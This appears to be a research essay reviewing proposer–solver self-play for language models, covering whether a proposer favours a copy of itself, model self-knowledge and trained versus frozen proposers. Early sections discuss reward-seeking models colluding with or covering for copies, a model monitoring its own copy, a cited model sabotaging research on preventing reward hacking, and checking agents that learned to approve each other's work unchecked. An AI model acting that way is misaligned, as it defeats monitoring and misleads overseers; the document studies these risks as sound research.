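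Even a model that seeks reward may not care about the reward of another role. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model does some work and then receives a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the work and the checking are separate episodes, even though the same weights produced both. By this definition, a proposal and the attempts to solve it are also separate episodes. The essay predicts that a model seeking reward on the current episode, if asked to monitor a copy of itself, would report the copy's misbehaviour, because staying silent would risk the monitor's reward and gain it nothing.

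Others, such as Anders and Alex on the forum LessWrong, suggest that early in reinforcement learning a model may pursue reward for every instance that shares its weights, because of what it learned from its original training text. They still think it will most likely end up pursuing reward on the current episode, particularly when training involves several agents. Alex Meinke disagrees with part of this reasoning. He points out that developers increasingly train models to hand work to copies of themselves, or to continue a task after their context has been condensed, and both kinds of training reward a model for treating other instances as part of the same effort. He also cites, as mild evidence, an experiment in which a model tried to sabotage research on preventing reward hacking so that its future instances could earn reward easily.

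A proposer–solver system has elements of both situations. The model works with another instance of itself, as in Meinke's examples, but the two receive separate and partly opposed rewards. If a model began with a broad concern for its copies, training would gradually remove that concern wherever acting on it lowered the proposer's reward. It would not discourage favours that left that reward unchanged.

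Several of the reward rules make such favours possible. In Tool-R0, problems with true solve rates of 25 and 75 per cent, the two edges of the full-reward band, earn the proposer almost the same average reward, 0.79 and 0.80. A proposer could therefore triple the solver's success rate by choosing the easier problems, without lowering its own average reward. Absolute Zero's rule also gives some easier and harder problems the same average reward, such as 0.47 for true solve rates of 10 per cent and about 53 per cent.

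But the proposer has less choice among the problems that earn the highest rewards. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26 per cent, so helping the solver by moving away from that rate lowers the proposer's reward. Choosing between problems with equal rewards would also require the proposer to predict solve rates accurately and take account of the shape of a reward formula that its prompt doesn't show.

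An easy problem may not benefit the solver. If all eight answers to a SPICE question are correct, the update reinforces none of them, so the question raises the solver's recorded reward without strengthening the behaviour that produced it. This might count as a benefit if the solver cared about the recorded reward, but not if it cared about having its behaviour reinforced.

### What the solver could give in return

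If the model acts to increase both roles' rewards, the proposer can write easier problems to raise the solver's reward, even if it gets nothing in return. But if each role acts only to increase its own reward, the proposer has a reason to cooperate only if the solver does something that increases the proposer's reward.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay about agents that care only about the present, explains how such an exchange could work without communication. In its main example, each agent in a series can press a button that gives it 1 point and takes 10 from the next agent. Even an agent that cares only about its own score has a reason not to press if the agents all reason alike and know it. Each can then infer that if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with −9 points, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, which leaves it with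 0. Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose is called superrationality.

The agents in this example all face the same button, but a proposer and a solver face different prompts and choices, so the proposer's decision to write an easier problem is weak evidence of what the solver will do. Cooperation is also harder because the proposer moves first. Once the solver sees a problem, failing on purpose can't make it any easier, so the solver would have to fail in return for a favour it had already received.

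Philosophers call this situation Parfit's hitchhiker, after a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver expects to be paid afterwards. Once safely in town, a traveller who considers only the consequences of paying has no reason to pay. In theory, reinforcement learning produces agents that don't return favours. Redwood Research warns against relying on this, because agents that had seized control of their own reward system could return a favour while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight regard for their helpers would be enough to make them do it. A solver would have to give up more to help the proposer. In SPICE, a deliberately wrong answer loses its whole reward of 1. If the other seven answers are right, it raises the proposer's reward by only 0.33, and the update makes the wrong answer less likely next time.

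*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself made Kimi K2.6 more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. According to this theory, an agent should judge an action only by its effects, and so should defect against a copy whose choice it can't affect. The result is an initial demonstration on one model, and a prisoner's dilemma is not a proposer–solver system. But like Krueger and colleagues' results, it suggests that this type of training reduces cooperation between copies.

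The argument that the two roles would help each other in exchange for help therefore looks weak for the systems built so far. It is more plausible that the proposer would help the solver without getting anything back, because a proposer that already valued the solver's reward could keep choosing easier problems whenever this didn't lower its own reward. This preference would probably make a small difference if the proposer's reward peaks at a single difficulty, and a larger one if the reward is equally high across a wide range of difficulties.

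### Cooperation that nobody intends

Two roles can also end up in an arrangement that suits both without either trying to help the other. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied an example in which two agents with shared weights check each other's work. Each agent solves a task and may accept the other's answer only after receiving the complete log of how the other reached it. The log is too long for the message limit, so the rules require both agents to reject every time.

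The feedback instead rewards accepting work without evidence. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. A correct verdict is worth 10 points, and the other agent's work was correct 87 per cent of the time, so accepting without evidence earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Over ten rounds, agents that started by following the rule began to accept each other's work unchecked. They wrote in their private notes that the rule must be too strict, since the feedback kept marking their rejections as wrong.

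Neither agent needs the other to cooperate, though this looks like a pact between copies. Accepting is the better choice for each agent whatever verdict the other gives. The agents' explicit reasoning is about how to get their own verdicts right, not how to help a partner. They also learned this from feedback in their memory, while their weights stayed the same. A proposer in Absolute Zero has no such memory and would have to learn through weight updates.

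Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward. Accepting without the log now carried a one-point penalty, whether or not the work was correct, and the algorithm credited each message, verdict and note with the result it controlled. On new sequences of tasks, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 to 1 per cent. This happened although the two agents still shared their weights, which suggests that the earlier reward, rather than any loyalty between copies, had sustained the mutual approval. When the training left out credit for the agents' own tasks, their success on those tasks dropped, because updates aimed at the verdicts had changed the same weights.

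A proposer and a solver could settle for an easy curriculum even if each responded only to its own reward. The steady rewards and repetitive problems would look much like deliberate cooperation.

No experiment has tested whether a proposer deliberately favours itself as the solver. One way to test this would be to vary the prompt's description of the solver while keeping the actual solver and the reward the same. Some prompts would describe the solver as a copy of the proposer, and others as an unrelated model with the same record of successes and failures. Without matching records, the proposer might adjust the difficulty because the description suggested a stronger or weaker solver. A proposer that had only learned which problems earn reward should write equally difficult problems for both. If it wrote easier problems for its supposed copy, within a range where difficulty didn't affect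 its own reward, that would be evidence of deliberate favour.

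## What a model can know about its own weaknesses

A proposer can adjust the difficulty of its problems only if it has information about what the solver will get wrong. Sharing weights with the solver does not guarantee this information, because a model can fail at a task with no internal sign that it is about to fail. A model can also set a very hard problem without any information about the solver.

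### Three ways a problem can be hard

A known weakness is a kind of problem that the model fails and can predict or represent as difficult. For example, a model might often trace nested loops incorrectly and also rate programs with nested loops as hard to trace. As the proposer, it could then write more of these programs.

A blind spot is a kind of problem that a model fails without representing that it will fail. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example from two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both correctly answered 623 to a school-level word problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the added text would change its answer, each model predicted that it would not. A proposer with this blind spot would not expect such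 a statement to cause an error, so it would use one only by accident.

A problem can also be easy to build but hard to solve, as in this made-up program:

```python
def f(a, b):
    a, b = int(a), int(b)
    if a < 2 or b < 2:
        return 0
    return a * b
```

The program multiplies two whole numbers and rejects 1, zero and negative numbers. Suppose the proposer picks 83 and 97. The output is 8051, and in an abduction task the solver must find an input that produces it. No other pair works, because 83 and 97 are both prime. The solver could answer 1 and 8051 if the program allowed 1, or 2 and 4025.5 if it lacked the line that drops fractions.

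A proposer can multiply 83 by 97 and ask the solver to factor the product, 8051. A solver that tests one prime after another needs 23 trial divisions to reach 83, though it could find both factors faster by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The proposer skips this work because it starts from the answer. It needs no self-knowledge to set the puzzle, only the general fact that multiplying is easier than factoring, and longer primes make the puzzle harder for any solver. A proposer whose problems often defeat the solver may therefore have found no weakness specific to that solver.

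### Trial and error

The proposer can find weaknesses without predicting them. If misleading statements happened to produce a good mix of right and wrong answers, training would lead the proposer to write more of them, whether or not the model represented why they worked. A proposer with separate weights, such as R-Zero's, can find weaknesses in the same way.

To measure how a proposer's questions changed during training in SPICE, Liu and colleagues saved the solver at step 200 and tested it on questions from proposers saved at successively later steps. Its success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent by step 640. The proposer had learned to write harder questions, but it could have learned this from reward alone. Testing the same questions on an unrelated solver would better show whether they targeted this one.

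Through trial and error, the reward can lead a proposer only to weaknesses that make the solver fail some of the time. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward when every attempt at a problem fails, and under majority voting, a unanimous wrong answer counts as a sign that the problem is too easy.

### Signals of difficulty inside the model

Trial and error is also slow, and an internal signal of difficulty could speed it up. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can check whether hidden states contain a given piece of information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from those states alone.

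Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained probes to predict a problem's difficulty without having the solver attempt it, since a single attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes. A generator model, which plays the proposer's part, wrote a pool of problems. For mathematics and code, the solver tried each problem eight times, and they counted a problem as useful if the solver succeeded one to three times. This range includes the solve rate at which Absolute Zero's average reward peaks. They then ran each problem through a frozen copy of the generator and trained the probe to predict from the copy's hidden states whether the problem was useful.

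The probes predicted this only moderately well. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on useful problems and the accuracy on all others, was between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even a weak signal has some value. If 10 per cent of problems are useful and a probe classifies 65 per cent of each kind correctly, keeping only the problems it accepts would raise the useful share to about 17 per cent.

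Wolf and colleagues trained the generator with the probe's score as its reward and no solver in the training loop, then ran the real solver on the new problems. The share of useful problems roughly doubled for code puzzles of Absolute Zero's induction type, from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent for a solver with 3 billion parameters and from 5.3 to 12.6 per cent for one with 7 billion. In software engineering, where the generator plants a bug for the solver to repair, the share rose from 9.8 to 19.6 per cent on unfamiliar repositories. The solver had only three attempts at each repair, and a problem counted as useful if one or two of them succeeded.

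Some of the improvement on code puzzles came from writing fewer broken programs. With the smaller solver, the share of valid puzzles rose from 67 to 91 per cent. If the published shares count invalid puzzles as not useful, as they appear to, the useful share of valid puzzles rose from about 15 to 22 per cent with the smaller solver and from about 8 to 14 per cent with the larger one, which is still a real shift in difficulty. A comparison run that rewarded the generator with actual solver results used more than twice as many solver attempts, but only 14.0 per cent of all its puzzles were useful. By the same calculation, the useful share of its valid puzzles stayed close to 15 per cent.

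The generator's range of topics narrowed at the same time. With the smaller solver, about 74 per cent of the code puzzles after training were about sorting order, while the most common topic before training made up 32 per cent. The probe may have learned more about which topics tend to be suitably hard than about how to judge individual problems.

Most of these results don't show whether a model knows its own limits, because the solver was usually a different model. In mathematics and code, the probe read the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B, while the solvers were older Qwen2.5 models. The same probe worked as a reward for a generator from another family, Mistral-7B, whose share of useful code puzzles rose from 5.2 to 9.6 per cent. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects the task rather than any particular generator. Software engineering was the only domain where one model, Qwen3.5-27B,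 wrote the problems, supplied the hidden states and attempted the solutions. The probe's balanced accuracy was lowest there, at 0.59, although the test was also harder, using repositories excluded from the probe's training.

### Do a model's own hidden states hold anything extra?

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict whether each of three open models would answer a question correctly. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of another model processing the same question.

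On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage over another model's. One possible reason is that two models typically both succeeded or both failed on 75 to 80 per cent of questions, which would make one model's hidden states a good substitute for the other's in predicting difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed.

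On those questions, a model's own hidden states had a small advantage in predicting its success on factual knowledge. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, their AUC on TriviaQA, a trivia test, was 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative's. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The model's own hidden states had no such advantage in mathematics, and on one of the two mathematics tests, other models' hidden states usually predicted its success better.

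This difference makes sense if success at trivia depends on which facts a particular model retained, while success at mathematics depends mostly on the structure of the problem. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding. Most proposer–solver systems train on mathematics or code, and at least for mathematics, a proposer with the solver's weights seems to have no better internal signal of whether the solver will succeed than a different model of similar ability does.

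A proposer does not necessarily use a signal that it has. Wolf and colleagues' untrained generator put only 10 per cent of its code puzzles in the smaller solver's useful range, although a probe found some information in its hidden states about which ones belonged there. The probe also had the complete problem to work from, whereas a proposer has to choose its words before the problem is complete.

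### Can a model predict its own results?

The ability to answer questions about one's own behaviour is a more explicit kind of self-knowledge. Research on it predates self-play with language models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models judged fairly reliably whether their own answers were correct, and that several models could learn through training to predict whether they knew an answer.

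Such predictions may draw only on general knowledge of what is hard. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore compared a model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about the first. The questions included what the second character of a response would be and whether an answer would be an even number. Both models trained on up to 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, so the second had the same evidence. Neither model could write out any reasoning before predicting.

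In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for correctness, which is closer to what a proposer needs. They trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Study | What the models predicted | Accuracy of self-prediction | Accuracy of another model |
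|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or doubts would sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly | 77.6% | 78.2% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

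The advantage in predicting short answers is large, and more data did not remove it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its self-predictions partly followed. The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although the further training included no self-prediction questions.

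The advantage did not extend to long responses. The models did no better than a simple guess at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating the answer and then working out the requested feature, which is possible for one word but not for a page. A solver often writes hundreds of words of reasoning before reaching an answer, so such a simulation probably can't predict whether it will succeed.

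Xiao and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, but accuracy is a weak measure here. Llama3-70B answered 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would have done about as well as either model. The comparison is therefore better evidence that models have no special advantage in predicting their own success than that either model can identify its own failures.

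Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether even a real advantage in self-prediction amounts to introspection. They compared the probabilities that 21 open models assign to sentences and words with the models' answers to direct questions about them, such as which of two sentences is better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of very different models. But they matched the probabilities of near-identical models just as well, including versions trained from a different random starting point, so similarity explained the match. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves.

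*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the two findings. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to learned concepts that a model naturally shares with itself, which need not involve any awareness of its own processing. The explanation makes little practical difference to a proposer, because the similarity is useful either way. But it would mean that a separate copy of the same original model could predict the solver nearly as well as a proposer that shares the solver's weights.

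Later work has not settled whether models have privileged self-access. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers about their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. But when Llama and Qwen models predicted each other, the stronger Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

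### Forecasting success on code

The studies above mostly test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than others do. A proposer also needs its predictions to be accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family, where successive models improved at this and were also less overconfident. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar overconfidence, with every model choosing to attempt more questions itself than it could answer correctly.

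Experience within a conversation helped only some models. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid a dollar if the model solved a task and cost it a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. At the end, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

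An overconfident proposer that relied on its own forecasts would tend to write problems that were too hard. If it aimed for a 50 per cent success rate, the solver would usually succeed less often. The reward could correct this over many updates, but trial and error would then set the difficulty, and the forecast would provide only a rough starting point.

In addition, researchers asked the models for these forecasts and, in most of the comparisons between models, trained them to make them. Absolute Zero prompts the model to write a hard puzzle, but not to predict how often the solver will succeed. A model that can make a forecast when asked may not make one while writing a problem.

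### Does shared knowledge prevent a real challenge?

Liu and colleagues argue that a proposer can't genuinely challenge a solver that has the same knowledge, so it drifts towards simpler, more repetitive questions. They call this problem information symmetry and list it, along with accumulating factual errors, as a reason why self-play without outside material stalls.

The argument is convincing for questions of fact. If the model knows when a bridge opened, the solver can probably answer a question about it, and if the model doesn't know, the proposer can't supply the right answer. The argument is much weaker for reasoning problems, because shared knowledge limits the topics a proposer can ask about more than how hard it can make the questions. In the factoring puzzle, both roles have the same knowledge of multiplication and prime numbers, but only the proposer knows which two primes it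 chose. In a deduction task, neither role needs to know the output beforehand, because Python computes it.

SPICE addresses this by showing documents only to the proposer. It takes passages of up to 5,992 tokens from a collection of 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with two systems that use no documents, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, and with a setup that uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a fixed proposer. They averaged the scores over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

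| Model in training | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed Qwen3-32B proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest for all four models, beating the next best method by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The larger outside proposer doesn't share the solver's knowledge, so if shared knowledge were the main obstacle, it should have consistently beaten R-Zero and Absolute Zero. It beat both only on Qwen3-4B, fell between them on OctoThinker-3B, and did worse than both on the other two models. But the larger proposer stayed fixed while the others adapted to their solvers, so its questions may have drawn on wider knowledge and still been the wrong difficulty.

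Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in two otherwise similar runs, which scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. This supports using documents, but it does not isolate the effect of hiding them from the solver, because documents also supply more reliable answers and a wider range of subjects. The subject matter clearly affects the results. Training with mathematics documents alone gave an average of 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning, while general documents alone gave 44.4 and 37.0.

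Two sample questions suggest that hidden knowledge may become less important as training proceeds. Both come from the same passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. At step 50, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states and the solver has to remember. By step 480, it asked about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The question gives the moon's diameter and distance and says the star is the same size as the Sun, so the only outside fact the solver needs is the Sun's diameter, which is common knowledge. It then has to compare ratios to find the star's distance. The difficulty is now in the reasoning, which a proposer without the document could in principle also have supplied. Two questions can't establish a trend, but in the later question the document seems to have provided good material and a checkable answer more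 than hidden knowledge.

### Giving the proposer a record of errors

The proposer can also receive information about the solver rather than about the world. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) built DiagEvo, which records the solver's recurring errors and gives the record only to the proposer. DiagEvo trains on mathematics problems with majority-vote labels.

After each round of training, a separate frozen model, the diagnostician, examines the solver's failures. It compares an attempt that agreed with the majority to one that didn't, finds the earliest point where their reasoning differs, and describes the cause in general terms. In one case, two attempts solved log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3 and both reached *x* = 3 ± 2√3. Only one checked that *x* must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The diagnostician recorded the cause as failing to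 check the allowed values after algebraic steps.

In the next round, the proposer writes some problems freely and aims others at a recorded cause. Causes behind more failures come up more often. Once agreement among the solver's answers to problems aimed at a cause averages at least 70 per cent, the system marks the cause as mastered and stops targeting it directly. For the missing check, agreement rose from 48.2 to 75.0 per cent. An earlier solver had accepted both 3 and −2 as solutions of √(*x* + 6) = *x*, but a later one tested both in the original equation and rejected −2.

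On Qwen3-8B, DiagEvo averaged 72.3 on five mathematics tests, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero. Part of this difference comes from a stricter data gate, which requires the most common answer to have a clear lead over the second most common. With the same gate but no error record, the average was 69.5, so the record and the targeting built on it added 2.8 points. The average on general-reasoning tests rose from 37.2 to 38.8, although the solver had practised only mathematics.

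If the proposer had already known the solver's recurring errors and aimed its problems at them, the record should have added little. The gain therefore suggests that, without the record, the proposer either lacked useful information about the solver or neglected it. The proposer is rewarded for problems on which about half the solver's answers agree, whatever causes the disagreement. It could therefore represent a weakness well and still have no incentive to target it over any other source of difficulty.

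The diagnostician did not need to be very capable to find this information. One with 4 billion parameters, half the size of the solver, produced the 2.8-point gain, and replacing it with a 235-billion-parameter one added only another point. The useful information seems to be fairly plain in the solver's written attempts. Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about predicting correctness. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the past results of eight different models, and it predicted each model's correctness better than a predictor trained on that model's results alone. In both studies, a record of past results was more useful than any special access a model might have to itself.

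DiagEvo keeps each role fixed while it trains the other, which suggests that the proposer and solver have separate weights. A proposer that shared the solver's weights might start with more information about the solver's weaknesses. The record of errors also organises the proposer's work by breaking mathematics into specific skills and combining them in new problems, which could help even if the errors were another model's. Giving the proposer a different solver's record would separate the benefit of this organisation from the benefit of information about its own solver's errors.

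The record can reveal some blind spots because it is based on what the solver did, not on what the model expected. But the diagnostician can detect a failure only when an attempt disagrees with the majority. If every attempt had accepted −2 as a solution, the record would show no error.

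## Does training the proposer help the solver?

Even with little information about the solver's weaknesses, a proposer could learn from its reward alone to write more useful problems. To test this, researchers can train two solvers from the same starting model, one with a trained proposer and one with a frozen proposer, and compare them on problems that neither proposer wrote. Training the proposer helps if the solver paired with the trained proposer improves more.

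Testing whether training the proposer helps the solver requires a comparison with a frozen proposer, because almost any practice can improve a model. If a solver starts at 40 per cent and reaches 46 with a frozen proposer and 47 with a trained one, self-play has added seven points, but training the proposer has added only one of them.

When the proposer and solver share weights, researchers can't freeze the proposer completely. They can stop rewarding the model for its proposals, but training it to solve problems still changes the weights it uses to write them. This solver-only training shows what the proposer's reward adds, but not how well training would have worked with a frozen proposer.

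### Why the proposer's reward can mislead

The proposer's reward can rise without benefit to the solver. The proposer may make fewer formatting mistakes or find problems like the scrambled-number puzzle.

The proposer's reward can also fall while the solver learns. Under Absolute Zero's rule, a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75. If practice raises its success rate to six of eight, the same kind of puzzle earns 0.25. A proposer that teaches well must keep finding harder problems to keep its reward steady.

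A small replication of Absolute Zero shows how far reward and learning can diverge. Wingard describes it on the forum LessWrong as a three-person team's final project for a training course. The team used a model with 3 billion parameters and restricted the problems to inverses modulo a prime. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Limiting the size of the prime made the problems easy enough for the model to solve about a quarter of them at the start.

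Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over the run, but the proposer's reward stayed low until about step 180. The model kept writing proposals in the wrong format, which earned a negative reward, and the system replaced them with problems the team had generated in advance. The proposer therefore contributed little to the solver's progress. The model then learned the format, and the proposer's reward rose to zero, the reward for a well-formatted problem that the solver always or never gets right. Held-out accuracy dropped at the same time. Wingard thinks it might have recovered in a longer run.

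### Trained against frozen proposers

Several projects have made the direct comparison. In the table, the Absolute Zero scores are averages over coding and mathematics, the R-Zero scores cover mathematics, and the Tool-R0 scores cover the use of software tools.

| System and starting model | Before training | Frozen proposer | Trained proposer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 (solver-only) | 46.8 | 1.4 |
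| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 4.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 1.6 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 1.5 |
| Tool-R0, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9 | 41.7 | 47.8 | 6.2 |

In Absolute Zero, training only the solver produced four fifths of the total gain. Zhao and colleagues caution that training the proposer may not currently be the most important part of their system.

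R-Zero keeps the roles in separate models, so its untrained proposer stays frozen while the solver trains. Training the proposer improved the solver's results for all four models, with 45 solver training steps in both conditions. The advantage for Qwen3-4B may be slightly smaller than the table shows, because Huang and colleagues elsewhere give the trained score as 49.1. Solvers with a trained proposer also scored 1.1 to 3.2 points higher on general reasoning. On those tests, Qwen3-8B scored 32.0 before training, 31.3 after training with the untrained proposer, and 34.5 after training with the trained one.

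Much of R-Zero's advantage seems to come from the variety of its problems. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for repetitive problems on Qwen3-4B, the solver scored 45.8 in mathematics and 28.7 in general reasoning, compared with 45.0 and 28.5 when the proposer was untrained. Training the proposer on difficulty alone therefore added very little in this experiment.

Tool-R0 shows the largest difference between training the proposer and freezing it. In the frozen version, Acikgoz and colleagues prompted the initial proposer for tasks and trained only the solver on them. The full system also gives the proposer and solver separate weights, which worked far better here than sharing them. But its proposer learns more than how to judge difficulty, because it also earns reward for correct formatting, for answers that use an available tool with all the required arguments, and for questions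 that fit their answers.

When the proposer was trained with every reward except the one for difficulty, the solver averaged 43.5, about two points more than with the frozen proposer. Including the difficulty reward added another four points. If these effects are additive, roughly two thirds of the benefit came from calibrating difficulty and one third from writing better-formed tasks.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also tested this in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* with PasoDoble, a system that trains two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. Its reward is 1.1 − *p*, where *p* is the solve rate, plus a small bonus for variety. The reward is zero if the solve rate is 20 per cent or less, or if the question is too similar to recent ones. They report that training both roles together was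 essential for every model, while the passages helped only models with at least 1.5 billion parameters.

PasoDoble's overall gains are a poor measure of how much training the proposer helps. Qwen3-4B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 35.3 to 51.2, but an initial round of supervised training to teach the model the required format had already raised it to 41.5. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved only from 11.7 to 12.1.

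The trained proposer did better in every row of the table. It also did better in the self-questioning system of Chen and colleagues, where it added 1.4 to 4.8 points. This consistency is more convincing than any of the smaller differences alone, because most of the published scores don't include a measure of variation between runs. A later experiment repeated training with Absolute Zero's method using different random seeds, and the average mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance.

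### Rewarding the proposer for measured improvement

All these proposers earned reward for difficulty, but a system can instead reward a proposer directly for how much the solver learns. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SOAR. The proposer and solver start as separate copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The goal is to improve on mathematics problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on such problems.

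At each step, the proposer writes four sets of 64 problems, with answers. The system trains four copies of the solver on each set for ten updates, tests them on 64 of the hard problems, and averages their results to reduce noise. Every problem in the set receives the same reward, which is the gain in accuracy over a copy without those updates.

The solver then returns to its earlier state, unless recent gains have averaged more than one percentage point. If they have, one of the copies trained on the best set becomes the new starting solver, and the proposer must improve on that one. The proposer is never given the hard problems, and they influence its training only through the reward.

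On a test of 64 problems, one extra correct answer raises the measured accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. A change of one point is therefore less than one problem, so the reward depends on very few successes.

To evaluate the proposers, Sundaram and colleagues took 128 problems from each and trained new solvers on these and the hard problems. They then tested the solvers on other hard problems that the original model had also failed 128 times. The table gives the percentage of these that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of school and competition mathematics.

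| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| With problems from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| With problems from a proposer rewarded for improvement | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 or 11.1 |
| With 128 curated MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

The starting model scores above zero because, given another 32 attempts, it occasionally solves a problem it had failed 128 times. The first OlympiadBench score for the improvement reward comes from a proposer trained to help with MATH, and the second from one trained to help with HARP. Neither proposer received any reward based on OlympiadBench.

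On MATH, solvers trained with a proposer rewarded for their improvement scored nearly as high as those trained on curated problems, and twice as high as those trained on hard problems alone. They still seldom succeeded on any single attempt, with an average accuracy of 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent after training on hard problems alone.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained solvers on problems from an untrained proposer. Some of these solvers did about as well as those with the trained proposer, but their results on MATH varied more. Training seems to have made the proposer produce useful problems more reliably rather than given it a new ability. On OlympiadBench, the solvers with trained and untrained proposers learned at more similar rates than on MATH.

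### What the difficulty reward changed

SOAR's comparison of its two types of trained proposer also shows how rewarding a proposer for difficulty can go wrong. New solvers trained on problems from one of the three difficulty-trained proposers made little or no progress on any of the test collections. The proposers' rewards had levelled off during training, so this failure was not visible in the rewards.

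Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, rated 55.5 per cent of the difficulty-trained proposers' answers correct, compared with 36.5 per cent for the improvement-trained proposers. But the difficulty-trained proposers' problems were much less varied. Their Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains, was 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained proposer and 32.0 and 34.7 for proposers rewarded for improvement on MATH and HARP respectively. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a solver stuck on hard problems.

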